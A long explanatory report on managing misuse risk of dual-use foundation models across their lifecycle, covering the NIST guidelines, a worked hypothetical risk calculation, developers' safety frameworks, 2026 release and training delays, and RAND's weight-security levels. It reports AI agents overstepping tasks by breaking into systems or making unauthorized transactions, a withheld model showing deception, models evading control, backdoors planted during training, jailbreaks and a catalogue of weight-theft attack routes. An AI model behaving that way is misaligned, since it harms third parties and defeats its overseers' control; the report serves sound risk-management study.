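# Managing the safety and security of dual-use foundation models across their lifecycle

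## What dual-use foundation models are and what has to be protected at each stage

A dual-use foundation model is a broadly trained AI model that is useful for many tasks and could also seriously help someone cause large-scale harm. The usual examples are the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software is as useful to a thief as to the bank's engineers, and both may type much the same request. In its first draft guidelines on such models, published in July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) traced the name to their "potential for both benefit and harm".

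The risks begin well before a model is released. People can steal it during training, and employees of its developer (the organisation that trains it and first makes it available) can misuse it before any customer has seen it. The risks can also continue after the developer withdraws the model, because copies can keep running.

### The definition and its three dangers

The usual US wording comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of voluntary guidelines numbered NIST AI 800-1, keeps that wording. A model meets the definition if it

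- learns from "broad data" and "generally uses self-supervision", which means that it learns by predicting parts of the data instead of relying on labels that people have written;
- has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it;
- works "across a wide range of contexts"; and
- is very good, or "could be easily modified" to become very good, at tasks that seriously endanger security, the economy or public health and safety.

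Adding safeguards does not take a model out of the definition, because the definition covers underlying ability, including ability that someone could bring out with a little more training. The size condition looks like the weakest of the four because, according to the same guidelines, parameter count is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and smaller, specialised models can also do harm.

One of the order's three examples of danger is a model that makes it much easier for non-experts to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. States that want such weapons often have their own scientists and laboratories, but a lone actor with little training does not. A model might explain a laboratory procedure to that person and work out why an attempt had failed, though the person would still need materials and equipment.

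Another is a model that automatically finds and exploits vulnerabilities, the software flaws that let intruders in. The worry is scale, since an automated search can cover a great many targets.

The remaining example is a model that evades human control through deception, which requires no malicious user. The guidelines repeat this example in their definition but mostly set it aside because they cover only deliberate misuse. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a US advocacy group, accepted that limit in its comments but asked NIST for guidelines on misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its makers did not intend. CAIP called this an equally important concern. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) partly answered the request with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten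 voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and breaks the limits its operator set.

### The standing of the NIST guidelines

On 15 January 2025, the AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST, released the second draft of the guidelines that Executive Order 14110 had called for. President Trump revoked the order five days later. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, more than 70 experts had commented on the July 2024 version. The second draft added appendices on model testing, cyber risk, and chemical and biological risk. It also put more weight on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what attackers can do with existing tools, and adapted the advice to developers who publish their models for download. Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025.

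As of early December 2026, NIST had announced neither a final version of NIST AI 800-1 nor a replacement. The second draft was still on NIST's list of current drafts when the list was updated in March 2026, but so was the superseded first draft, so being listed does not show that anyone is working on it. On 24 November 2026, NIST published a new draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. It covers part of the same subject, the measurement of uplift, meaning the extra ability a person gains from using a model. NIST AI 800-1 therefore remains an unfinished, voluntary document, and the order that led to it is no longer in force. It is useful for its detailed description of the procedures.

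The body that wrote it has changed its name twice. In June 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it published model evaluations under that name until the summer of 2026. It has since become the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and NIST's page of that title describes it as the AI industry's main contact in the US government for testing and joint research. The new wording comes from Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA page updated this November, gives the order as the reason NASA changed its own wording. Recent federal documents therefore write "SI" where earlier ones wrote "AI".

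### What there is to protect

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can alter the model and run it on suitable computers. Most users of a commercial model have no access to its weights. They send requests through an API, an interface to the model on the provider's computers, and receive only its answers.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. A hospital might fine-tune a model to fit its records, and an attacker might do it to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through the API without giving them the weights. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that this can also make a model refuse less often.

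A safeguard is any measure that makes a model harder to misuse. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, covers five: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model further to behave safely, monitoring its use, controlling who has access, and testing it before release. If someone steals the weights, monitoring and access control no longer apply, because they run on the provider's computers. Refusal training remains in the stolen weights, but fine-tuning can undo it. Data filtering is harder to undo because the model never learned the dangerous material, although a capable thief could try to teach it.

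### One model from plan to withdrawal

Suppose a developer plans a general model that should write and check software better than its last one.

At the planning stage there is no model to steal or misuse, and the main danger is a bad forecast of its risks. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises the developer to study similar models already in use and to write threat profiles, which set out who might misuse the model, which chain of tasks leads to harm, how much the model would help with each task, and what the harm would be. One ability may need several profiles, since a criminal gang and a state would use automated flaw-finding differently. The developer can still change the training data, build stronger security first, or postpone the project. If the model's safety will depend on keeping it secret, the institute advises against building it until the risk of theft is low enough.

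Once training starts, the model's weights need protection, because even unfinished versions can be worth stealing. Attackers can also corrupt the model during training. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who prepare training examples can plant instructions in them, and people who rate the model's answers can falsify the ratings used to train it. Either may leave a backdoor, a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. If the developer notices in time, it can retrain from an earlier saved version, at considerable cost. Otherwise it releases a corrupted model, which Batzolis and colleagues argue can seldom be repaired by controls added at release alone. They therefore place the least reversible security decisions at the model-building stage. Their 32-stage scheme synthesises earlier literature and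 includes no new measurements, so this is a reasoned judgement, though a plausible one.

The next stage is internal use, when employees try the model out and may set it to work as an agent, which acts through software tools with little supervision. An employee could use a version without safeguards to cause harm. An agent could also overstep its task without being prompted to. NIST, NSA and CISA mention agents that break into other organisations' systems, contact outsiders or carry out financial transactions without authorization. They advise developers to give each agent only the access its task requires, to restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible, and to build a fast way of shutting it down. Although the developer can stop an agent within moments and close an employee's account, it cannot undo a break-in at another company or recover weights that have left its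 network.

In a limited release, the developer gives selected outsiders access to the model through an API. They might be security professionals who use it to find and repair flaws before the wider public gets the same ability. Some of them may misuse it or lose their passwords to someone who will, and real use will reveal weaknesses that testing missed. The developer can still respond effectively because it knows who the users are, holds the weights, and can restore an earlier version or cut off access, but it cannot take back answers the model has already sent.

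A developer can release a model to the public through an API or as open weights, which anyone can download, and this choice determines how much it can later undo. An API open to everyone exposes the model to more attackers, and tricks for getting round safeguards spread quickly, but the developer can still block accounts, add filters or shut down the service. After releasing the weights, the developer can undo very little. It can ask hosting sites to remove versions altered for misuse, but copies on private computers will remain. The U.S. AI Safety Institute therefore suggests offering a model through an API first, to learn its effects before making the weights public.

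Withdrawing a model shuts down the service, but the weights still exist and work as well as they did on the day of release. The developer therefore has to guard the archived weights or destroy them. Even so, most of the lifecycle schemes that Batzolis and colleagues compared have no decommissioning stage. The marginal risk shrinks once freely available tools can do the same things, but that depends on the progress of other models, which the developer doesn't control.

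Regulators see the least early in a model's lifecycle, when developers choose the training data and set limits on what the model should be able to do. Mistakes made then are also the hardest to correct. Batzolis and colleagues sorted the provisions of NIST's general AI risk framework, the EU AI Act and an international management standard by lifecycle stage, and found that those calling for documents, logs and reports cluster around distribution and use.

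### Unauthorized access and unauthorized use

Two kinds of failure can occur at all these stages. Unauthorized access means getting into a model or its weights without being granted access, as when a hacker copies the weights from a server. Unauthorized use means misusing access that was legitimately granted, as when a paying customer gets the model to write an attack program. Such misuse can include breaking the terms of service or jailbreaking, which is wording requests to get around the safeguards.

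Defences against intruders have little in common with defences against customers who misuse the model. Against intruders, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends limiting how many employees can access the weights, requiring two people to act together, blocking large outward transfers of data, and hiring testers to attempt a break-in. These measures don't stop customers, who have valid accounts. Stopping them takes account limits, human review and classifiers, which are separate models that scan requests or answers and flag or block dangerous ones. Batzolis and colleagues make the same distinction, matching outsiders with controls on the perimeter and supply chain, and legitimate users with controls on the model's inputs, outputs and permissions.

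Theft of the weights has wider consequences than a jailbreak, because a thief can run the model privately, without any of the filters or account checks. A jailbreak gives the customer some dangerous answers, but the model stays with the developer.

The boundary between misuse and unauthorized access is not always clear. An engineer who is authorized to handle the weights and carries them out of the building has misused granted access, yet the guidelines cover insiders under protection against unauthorized access, which seems right because the result is a stolen model. In extraction, a customer can send enormous numbers of ordinary requests and use the answers to build an imitation, so legitimate access ends in something close to theft. An agent that exceeds its instructions fits neither term, since no person has broken in or abused an account.

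### The seven objectives

The U.S. AI Safety Institute arranges its advice under seven objectives. The table uses "red team" for testers who play the part of attackers.

| Objective | What the developer does | When it mainly applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse risk | Forecasts abilities, writes threat profiles, estimates how likely and how bad each harm would be | Before training |
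| 2. Plan to manage misuse risk | Matches safeguards to expected abilities and settles what to do if they prove too weak | Every stage |
| 3. Protect the model from unauthorized access, if necessary | Estimates the risk of theft and applies security to match | Every stage |
| 4. Measure misuse risk | Tests dangerous abilities and sets red teams against the safeguards | During and after training, and again inside a finished product |
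| 5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployments | Adds safeguards, estimates the risk that remains, then releases, narrows or delays | Before each release |
| 6. Monitor and respond to misuse | Watches for misuse, handles incidents, protects and rewards people who report flaws | After release |
| 7. Disclose risk management practices | Publishes reports and shares information on incidents | Every stage |

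The words "if necessary" in the third objective allow for models that pose little danger if they leak. A developer that plans to publish its weights does not rely on long-term secrecy either, although it may want to keep them secure until it has finished testing.

A developer has to return to earlier objectives on the list. Monitoring after release should change the threat profiles for the next model, and after a bad test result the developer has to go back to its plan. In its *Response to the RFC* (request for comments) on the first draft, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked NIST to reorder the objectives to follow the product's life, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. The second draft has a diagram that places the objectives on the lifecycle, but it still has no separate objective for internal use. Its advice on internal use,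 such as logging employees' conversations with a model and keeping the safeguards switched on for staff, is in an appendix.

### Why the procedures became urgent in 2026

That thin treatment of internal use mattered more in 2026, when models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious software flaws at scale. A cyberattack can happen entirely on computers, so it faces fewer physical obstacles than a biological attack, which still requires materials and laboratory work. The US government's Executive Order 14409 gives special attention to models whose cyber ability passes a classified threshold.

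The same ability creates danger earlier, because a model that can break into systems can do so during its own training or testing. NIST, NSA and CISA now tell developers to design their security expecting that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". If so, test environments with ordinary weaknesses are no longer adequate, even if they might have contained an earlier model.

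### The difficulties NIST lists

The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges that these methods are immature. More data, computing power and parameters tend to improve a model, but they don't reliably indicate whether it will acquire a particular dangerous skill. A general-purpose model may also end up in products its developer never thought of. Since the first plans rest on forecasts, the guidelines advise testing more often during training when a forecast is uncertain.

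Test results may also overstate or understate real-world risk. Cheap early tests can suggest a dangerous ability that more realistic ones do not confirm. Even a real ability may add little risk if the attacker lacks the materials for the rest of the plan or already has better tools. Tests may understate risk because testers can have less time, money or specialist knowledge than a determined attacker, and they cannot ethically rehearse the whole crime. Knowledge about weapons is often secret, so a developer may be unable to hire anyone who can say whether a model's answer would work.

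Safeguards are brittle. A model trained to decline harmful requests will often comply when an adversary rephrases the request or adds extra text to it. Developers have few techniques for judging whether a safeguard is adequate under real conditions, so they may have to decide whether to release a model without knowing how long its safeguards will hold.

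## Deciding which safeguards a model needs before work or release goes ahead

Developers have to decide, on incomplete evidence, how much protection a model needs and whether they have provided it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute divides this decision into steps that begin before training and end with a choice about release. A hypothetical example can illustrate these steps. A developer plans a coding model, Model K, that it expects to be unusually good at finding software flaws. All figures for Model K are invented, and a real developer would often have a wide range instead of a single number.

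### Forecasts and threat profiles

The developer starts with proxy models, which are already in use and probably have similar abilities to the planned model. It gathers evidence on how often people have misused them, how much they help with harmful work and how well their safeguards have held. The institute also suggests looking at much weaker models, because if one of them already poses a danger, the developer needs to test the planned model for it too. In the example, the closest proxy can exploit 30 out of 100 practice flaws, and the developer expects Model K to exploit between 45 and 65.

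The developer then writes threat profiles, each tracing how one kind of attacker could use the model to cause a particular harm. One profile for Model K concerns criminal gangs that lock hospitals' computers and demand a ransom. A gang has to find a flaw in software that a hospital exposes to the internet, write a program to exploit it, spread through the network, lock the files and collect the money. Model K would help a great deal with finding and exploiting flaws, somewhat with spreading, and hardly at all with collecting the money. If collecting the money is the bottleneck, help with finding flaws will lead to few extra attacks. Technical tests cannot show which task is the bottleneck, so the developer also needs case studies and people who know how gangs work.

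A foreign spy agency needs a separate profile. It already employs experts, so it gains less from an ordinary customer account than a gang does, and it may be far more interested in stealing the model's weights.

### Subtracting what attackers can already do

For each profile, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Suppose 25 gangs now attack hospitals with existing tools, each trying 12 times a year and succeeding 6% of the time. That makes 25 × 12 × 0.06 = 18 successful attacks a year. If anyone could use Model K without safeguards, the developer expects 30 gangs to try 20 times a year each and succeed 8% of the time, which makes 48 successful attacks. The marginal risk is the difference, 30 extra successful attacks a year. At $8 million of damage each, that comes to $240 million a year.

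The U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to account for barriers outside the model when estimating risk, such as limited access to physical materials and society's readiness to defend itself. Developers should also revise the estimate when circumstances change. If hospitals start repairing flaws faster, both totals fall. If someone publishes a free model as good as Model K, the existing total rises to 48 and Model K's marginal risk drops to zero, even though hospitals are worse off.

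### Testing the model, then the safeguards

The developer first runs cheap automated tests, which should be used to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Model K exploits 60 of the 100 practice flaws, so the tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability. The developer then runs a slower, more realistic exercise in which specialists build ten imitation hospital networks. The specialists try to get the best performance out of the model by improving the prompts, connecting it to software tools and fine-tuning it, because a serious attacker would do the same. Model K completes the whole attack on four networks. The specialists raise their estimate of the real success rate from 8% to 10%, which puts the total without safeguards at 60 attacks a year and the marginal risk at 42.

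Next, a red team attacks the safeguards. The institute recommends giving the team a clear goal, a measure of success, a reason to try hard, and at least as much information as an attacker would have. To make up for the team's limited time, the developer can give it extra access or split a hard task into easier pieces. If the team works on a harmless substitute task, that task should be at least as easy as the harmful one. Otherwise, the team might fail only because the substitute was too hard.

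Model K has refusal training and a classifier. The red team tries 50 times to get usable attack help from it and succeeds 5 times, so the safeguards appear to stop 90% of misuse.

### Residual risk and the margin of safety

Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. For Model K it is 10% of 42, or 4.2 extra attacks a year, and the developer has decided in advance to tolerate up to 6.

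The institute advises leaving a margin of safety between the estimated risk and the risk the model may really pose, because attackers keep learning after release. The margin should be larger when the harm is more severe or the estimate less certain. Model K's developer doubles its estimate to 8.4, which is too high. The developer can add safeguards, take more time to measure, release the model to fewer people, or postpone the release or cancel it. It chooses to give Model K to a small group of vetted security firms while it improves the classifier.

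The red team then makes 50 new attempts and succeeds in 2. This lowers the estimate to 1.7 attacks, or 3.4 with the margin, which seems to justify a general release, but 50 attempts are too few to rely on. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true success rate could be almost 14%, which would mean about 5.8 attacks, or 11.5 with the margin. The developer extends the exercise to 200 attempts, of which 6 succeed. The true success rate is now unlikely to exceed 6.4%, which gives 2.7 attacks, or 5.4 with the margin, so the developer releases the model.

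The calculation has two large gaps. It covers only misuse by customers, and a thief with the weights would face no classifier. It also assumes that if 3% of the red team's attempts succeed, 3% of criminals' attempts will too, but one gang that finds a reliable jailbreak can use it in every attack and sell it to others.

Doubling the estimate was also a guess. Anthropic used to set similar numerical rules, including a sixfold buffer below a danger threshold, but dropped them in 2024. The company explains in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

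### What three developers have written down

Developers usually set capability thresholds in advance and attach protections to them. The table compares the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. The last two predate the models of 2026. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases, so its 2025 framework is a better guide to its categories than to its current standards.

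| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training; a higher threshold for replacing rare experts in making novel weapons | "High": meaningful help to novices with known threats; "Critical": helping experts create highly dangerous new ones | Enough help to actors with low or medium resources to add severe harm |
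| Cyberattacks | No threshold | "High": automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting useful flaws; "Critical": doing so against many hardened systems without human help | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe harm |
| AI research | Replacing all the company's researchers, or doubling the pace of AI progress | "High": like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer; "Critical": fully automated AI research | Progress well above historical rates; a higher threshold for automating any of Google's AI research teams |
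| Protections | Classifiers, vetting, red teams and security controls for weapons; logging, alignment checks and security research for AI research | "High": safeguards before release; "Critical": safeguards during development too | A level of security for the weights, and a reasoned safety case before release |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

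The empty cyber row is surprising, since cyber ability made these procedures urgent in 2026 and the US government has a classified threshold for it. Anthropic points out that the policy covers only the most catastrophic risks and that the company handles others elsewhere. Readers still cannot tell from the policy how much hacking ability would lead Anthropic to hold a model back.

Anthropic defines its AI-research threshold most exactly. Models cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. They also cross it if the company observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, in a way that points to further acceleration. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in an ordinary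 year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a developer at double speed would achieve an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. A July 2026 revision settled a disputed case by specifying that AI tools do not cross the threshold if they only make up for a slowdown that has other causes and overall progress stays constant.

All three companies allow exceptions that depend on their competitors. OpenAI's 2025 text allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change and judge that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk. Google DeepMind presents its security levels as recommendations to the whole field, and their value depends on other developers adopting them too.

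Anthropic's position has changed the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed it to release a model only if the model was well short of the next threshold or had the required safeguards. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic doesn't unconditionally promise to do the latter. For models that could replace rare weapons experts, for example, Anthropic recommends security that would probably have to withstand well-resourced attackers, but promises only to extend its existing protections to more kinds of misuse. It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may be less safe.

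That argument is reasonable, but every developer can make it about the others. Anthropic limits it in two ways. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead, or if every rival at that level has made a strong case for safety that Anthropic has not matched. It concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition holds.

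### Thresholds based on training compute

Governments have often used a simpler measure, the number of operations used to train a model. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, and inspectors can check it without interpreting tests of dangerous abilities.

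The drawback of a compute threshold is that the same ability takes less compute to reach over time. If algorithms improve threefold each year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a model that needs 10^26 operations today could be matched two years later with a ninth as many, about 1.1 × 10^25. The later model would be just as dangerous but fall far below the old US threshold. A compute threshold therefore works better as a signal to start testing than as a way of choosing safeguards. Anthropic used one this way in 2024, requiring a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, or after six months of other improvements.

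### Decisions in the autumn of 2026

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The case shows that a developer may withhold a model because of how it behaves, even without finding that it would help attackers too much.

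In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described several delays that apply at different stages. Some news reports did not distinguish between them.

- **Training.** Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the reasons, which were mainly to improve the security of the weights and the quality of the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible fear of one, had prompted the delay.
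- **Release.** The company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes this passage, along with another about limiting employees' use of a frontier model while the company strengthened its monitoring.
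- **Use in research.** For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes this as an experiment.

The release pause closely follows the Model K procedure. The developer tested a safeguard, found it too weak for the model's abilities and held the model back. The training delay applies the same reasoning earlier, so that the company can improve its security before there are new weights to steal. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei added that the training delay could be extended if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

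Views differ on how much time the measures gain. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" for companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, largely because research continues during the delay. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Both views can be right, since six weeks may take away much of a company's lead while hardly changing when the technology arrives.

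The 14-day wait may do more, if Anthropic keeps to it. Lifland estimates that following it throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They use the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result is not independent confirmation. They explain that the delay is short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day offer almost absurdly inadequate and wants development to stop.

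These forecasts measure only postponement, not whether Anthropic's weights will be harder to steal in January. The training delay was mainly meant to make the weights harder to steal, so that would be a fairer test of it.

### Whether developers judge themselves reliably

In every framework described here, the company that wants to release the model also decides whether it is safe enough. A dispute over Anthropic's August 2026 risk report offers a rare check on such a decision, because an outside evaluator saw the private version of the report.

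Anthropic reported publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, the threshold in its policy. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

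METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also estimated the rate of progress in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports this as about twice the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

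Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current models. The policy allows this, since either an observed or an expected doubling counts. The change may reflect three more months of progress or a belated correction. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers move faster.

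This evidence suggests that Anthropic measured itself fairly well, since its private estimate almost matched METR's figure, but reported the result poorly. The public report did not convey the uncertainty in the estimate, which mattered most because the estimate was so close to the threshold. This is one case at one company, and it came to light only because the company gave METR access.

The policy also gives Anthropic an incentive to judge a model to be just below the AI-research threshold. If Anthropic concludes that a model crosses the threshold, it must obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report. Otherwise, it must obtain one only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks. Unless the trust steps in, Anthropic can therefore avoid the review that might show its judgment was wrong. Anthropic invited METR anyway, but a better rule would require the review whenever the range of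 plausible estimates includes the threshold.

### Whether marginal risk is too uncertain to use

Marginal risk is the difference between two uncertain estimates, so it is more uncertain than either. For Model K, the developer estimated 60 attacks a year without safeguards and 18 from existing tools, a difference of 42. If each estimate could be off by a third, the difference could be as low as 40 − 24 = 16 or as high as 80 − 12 = 68. Nobody has a reliable count of gangs, let alone of the attacks they would attempt with a tool that does not exist yet. A developer under commercial pressure could therefore choose convenient assumptions without saying anything plainly false.

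The method can also let risk build up. Suppose developers may release any model that adds no more than 10% to the risk already present. Eight releases could then comply with the rule and still more than double the risk, if each added the full 10% (1.1^8 ≈ 2.14).

One reply is that ignoring existing tools would still leave guesswork, because the total of 60 attacks is also an estimate. Using that total alone would also block models that would help hospitals find and repair flaws in their systems but give attackers nothing new.

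A rough estimate of marginal risk can also be enough to show that a model needs safeguards, but it is less useful for showing that those safeguards are sufficient. Even the lowest figure for Model K, 16 extra attacks, is well above the 6 its developer will tolerate, so the model clearly needs safeguards. With the improved classifier and the margin of safety, the estimate ranges from about 2 attacks to almost 9, so the risk could still be above the limit. The case for general release was therefore weaker than it seemed earlier, and the developer would have done better to keep the model with the vetted firms until it had evidence from real use.

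Disclosure helps somewhat with the build-up of risk from many small increases. Anthropic has committed to acknowledging when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model appears to add little to the risk from rival models. When Anthropic relies on that comparison, it must also describe how the model's capabilities and safeguards compare with those of its rivals. Readers can then see the total risk growing, although the policy does not limit it.

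Lifland accepts that contested judgements are unavoidable given the state of risk assessment. He does not trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits, so he supports giving governments the power to block training and releases, even though he expects many problems. To slow AI development, he would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research than make each step depend on a safety assessment.

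## Protecting model weights from theft

The residual-risk estimate for Model K, the hypothetical coding model, covered only misuse by customers. If criminals stole the weights and shared copies, the estimate would return to the 42 extra attacks a year that the developer expected without safeguards, no matter how well the classifier had performed against the red team.

### Why a stolen copy escapes the safeguards

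The account checks, classifiers and logs that surround a model are separate programs on the developer's servers, so someone who steals the weights can run the model on other computers without them. The developer can't cut off the thief's access or use logs to see how the stolen model is being used, and later improvements to the classifiers don't affect the stolen copy.

Running a stolen model costs very little compared with training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, a US research organisation, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than $5 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). A thief also needs to know the model's architecture (how its parts are arranged), but might work it out from the weights. The report counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible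 leaks of leading models, citing cases at Meta and Mistral.

An intruder who gets only an account or a key is easier to stop than one who gets the weights. In April 2026 contractors improperly obtained a key to Claude Mythos Preview, but Anthropic could cut them off because they never reached the weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the company's report.

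### RAND's attackers, routes and security levels

Most discussions of weight security use the scale from RAND's 2024 report. For that report, Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and their colleagues interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights.

| Category | Vectors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in software that the victim has not updated |
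| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee, cracking a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A backdoor hidden in the login product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure extra copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploiting flaws in machine-learning software |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reading signals that leak from equipment |
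| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Planting a device, an armed break-in |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Going through a vendor that has access |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, placing a spy as a job candidate |

Attackers have already used the vast majority of these attack methods against real organisations, and some need few resources. A $180 USB cable, for example, can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The breach of the password company LastPass began when attackers exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had released a fix more than two years earlier.

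RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines a matching security level for each. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an operation in the strongest class to an effort by 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main protections it adds |
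|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted interfaces to the weights, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
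| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services, which can run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, very strict limits on suppliers, personal protection for key staff, eight independent layers |

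RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that can "likely" thwart its attackers, but says only that a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with the technology then available.

The researchers asked experts to score how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), to decide which protections belong at which level. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes but more than 1 for at least one of the two stronger ones. Defences against those eight matter mainly to a developer that expects state attackers.

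Each score describes a single operation against an average technology company with SL1 security, so it understates the danger from repeated attempts. If each operation has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 40 independent operations succeeds is 87% (1 − 0.95^40). RAND also suspects that its experts underestimated state attackers. Several national security experts told the researchers that the public never learns of the vast majority of such operations. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones, so the lower half of the scale is more reliable.

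### Restricting access to the weights

Each copy of the weights is a separate target, so at SL2 a developer keeps them only on servers and tracks every copy. Thiergart (May 2025) mentioned in *Security* that some researchers still had weights on their laptops.

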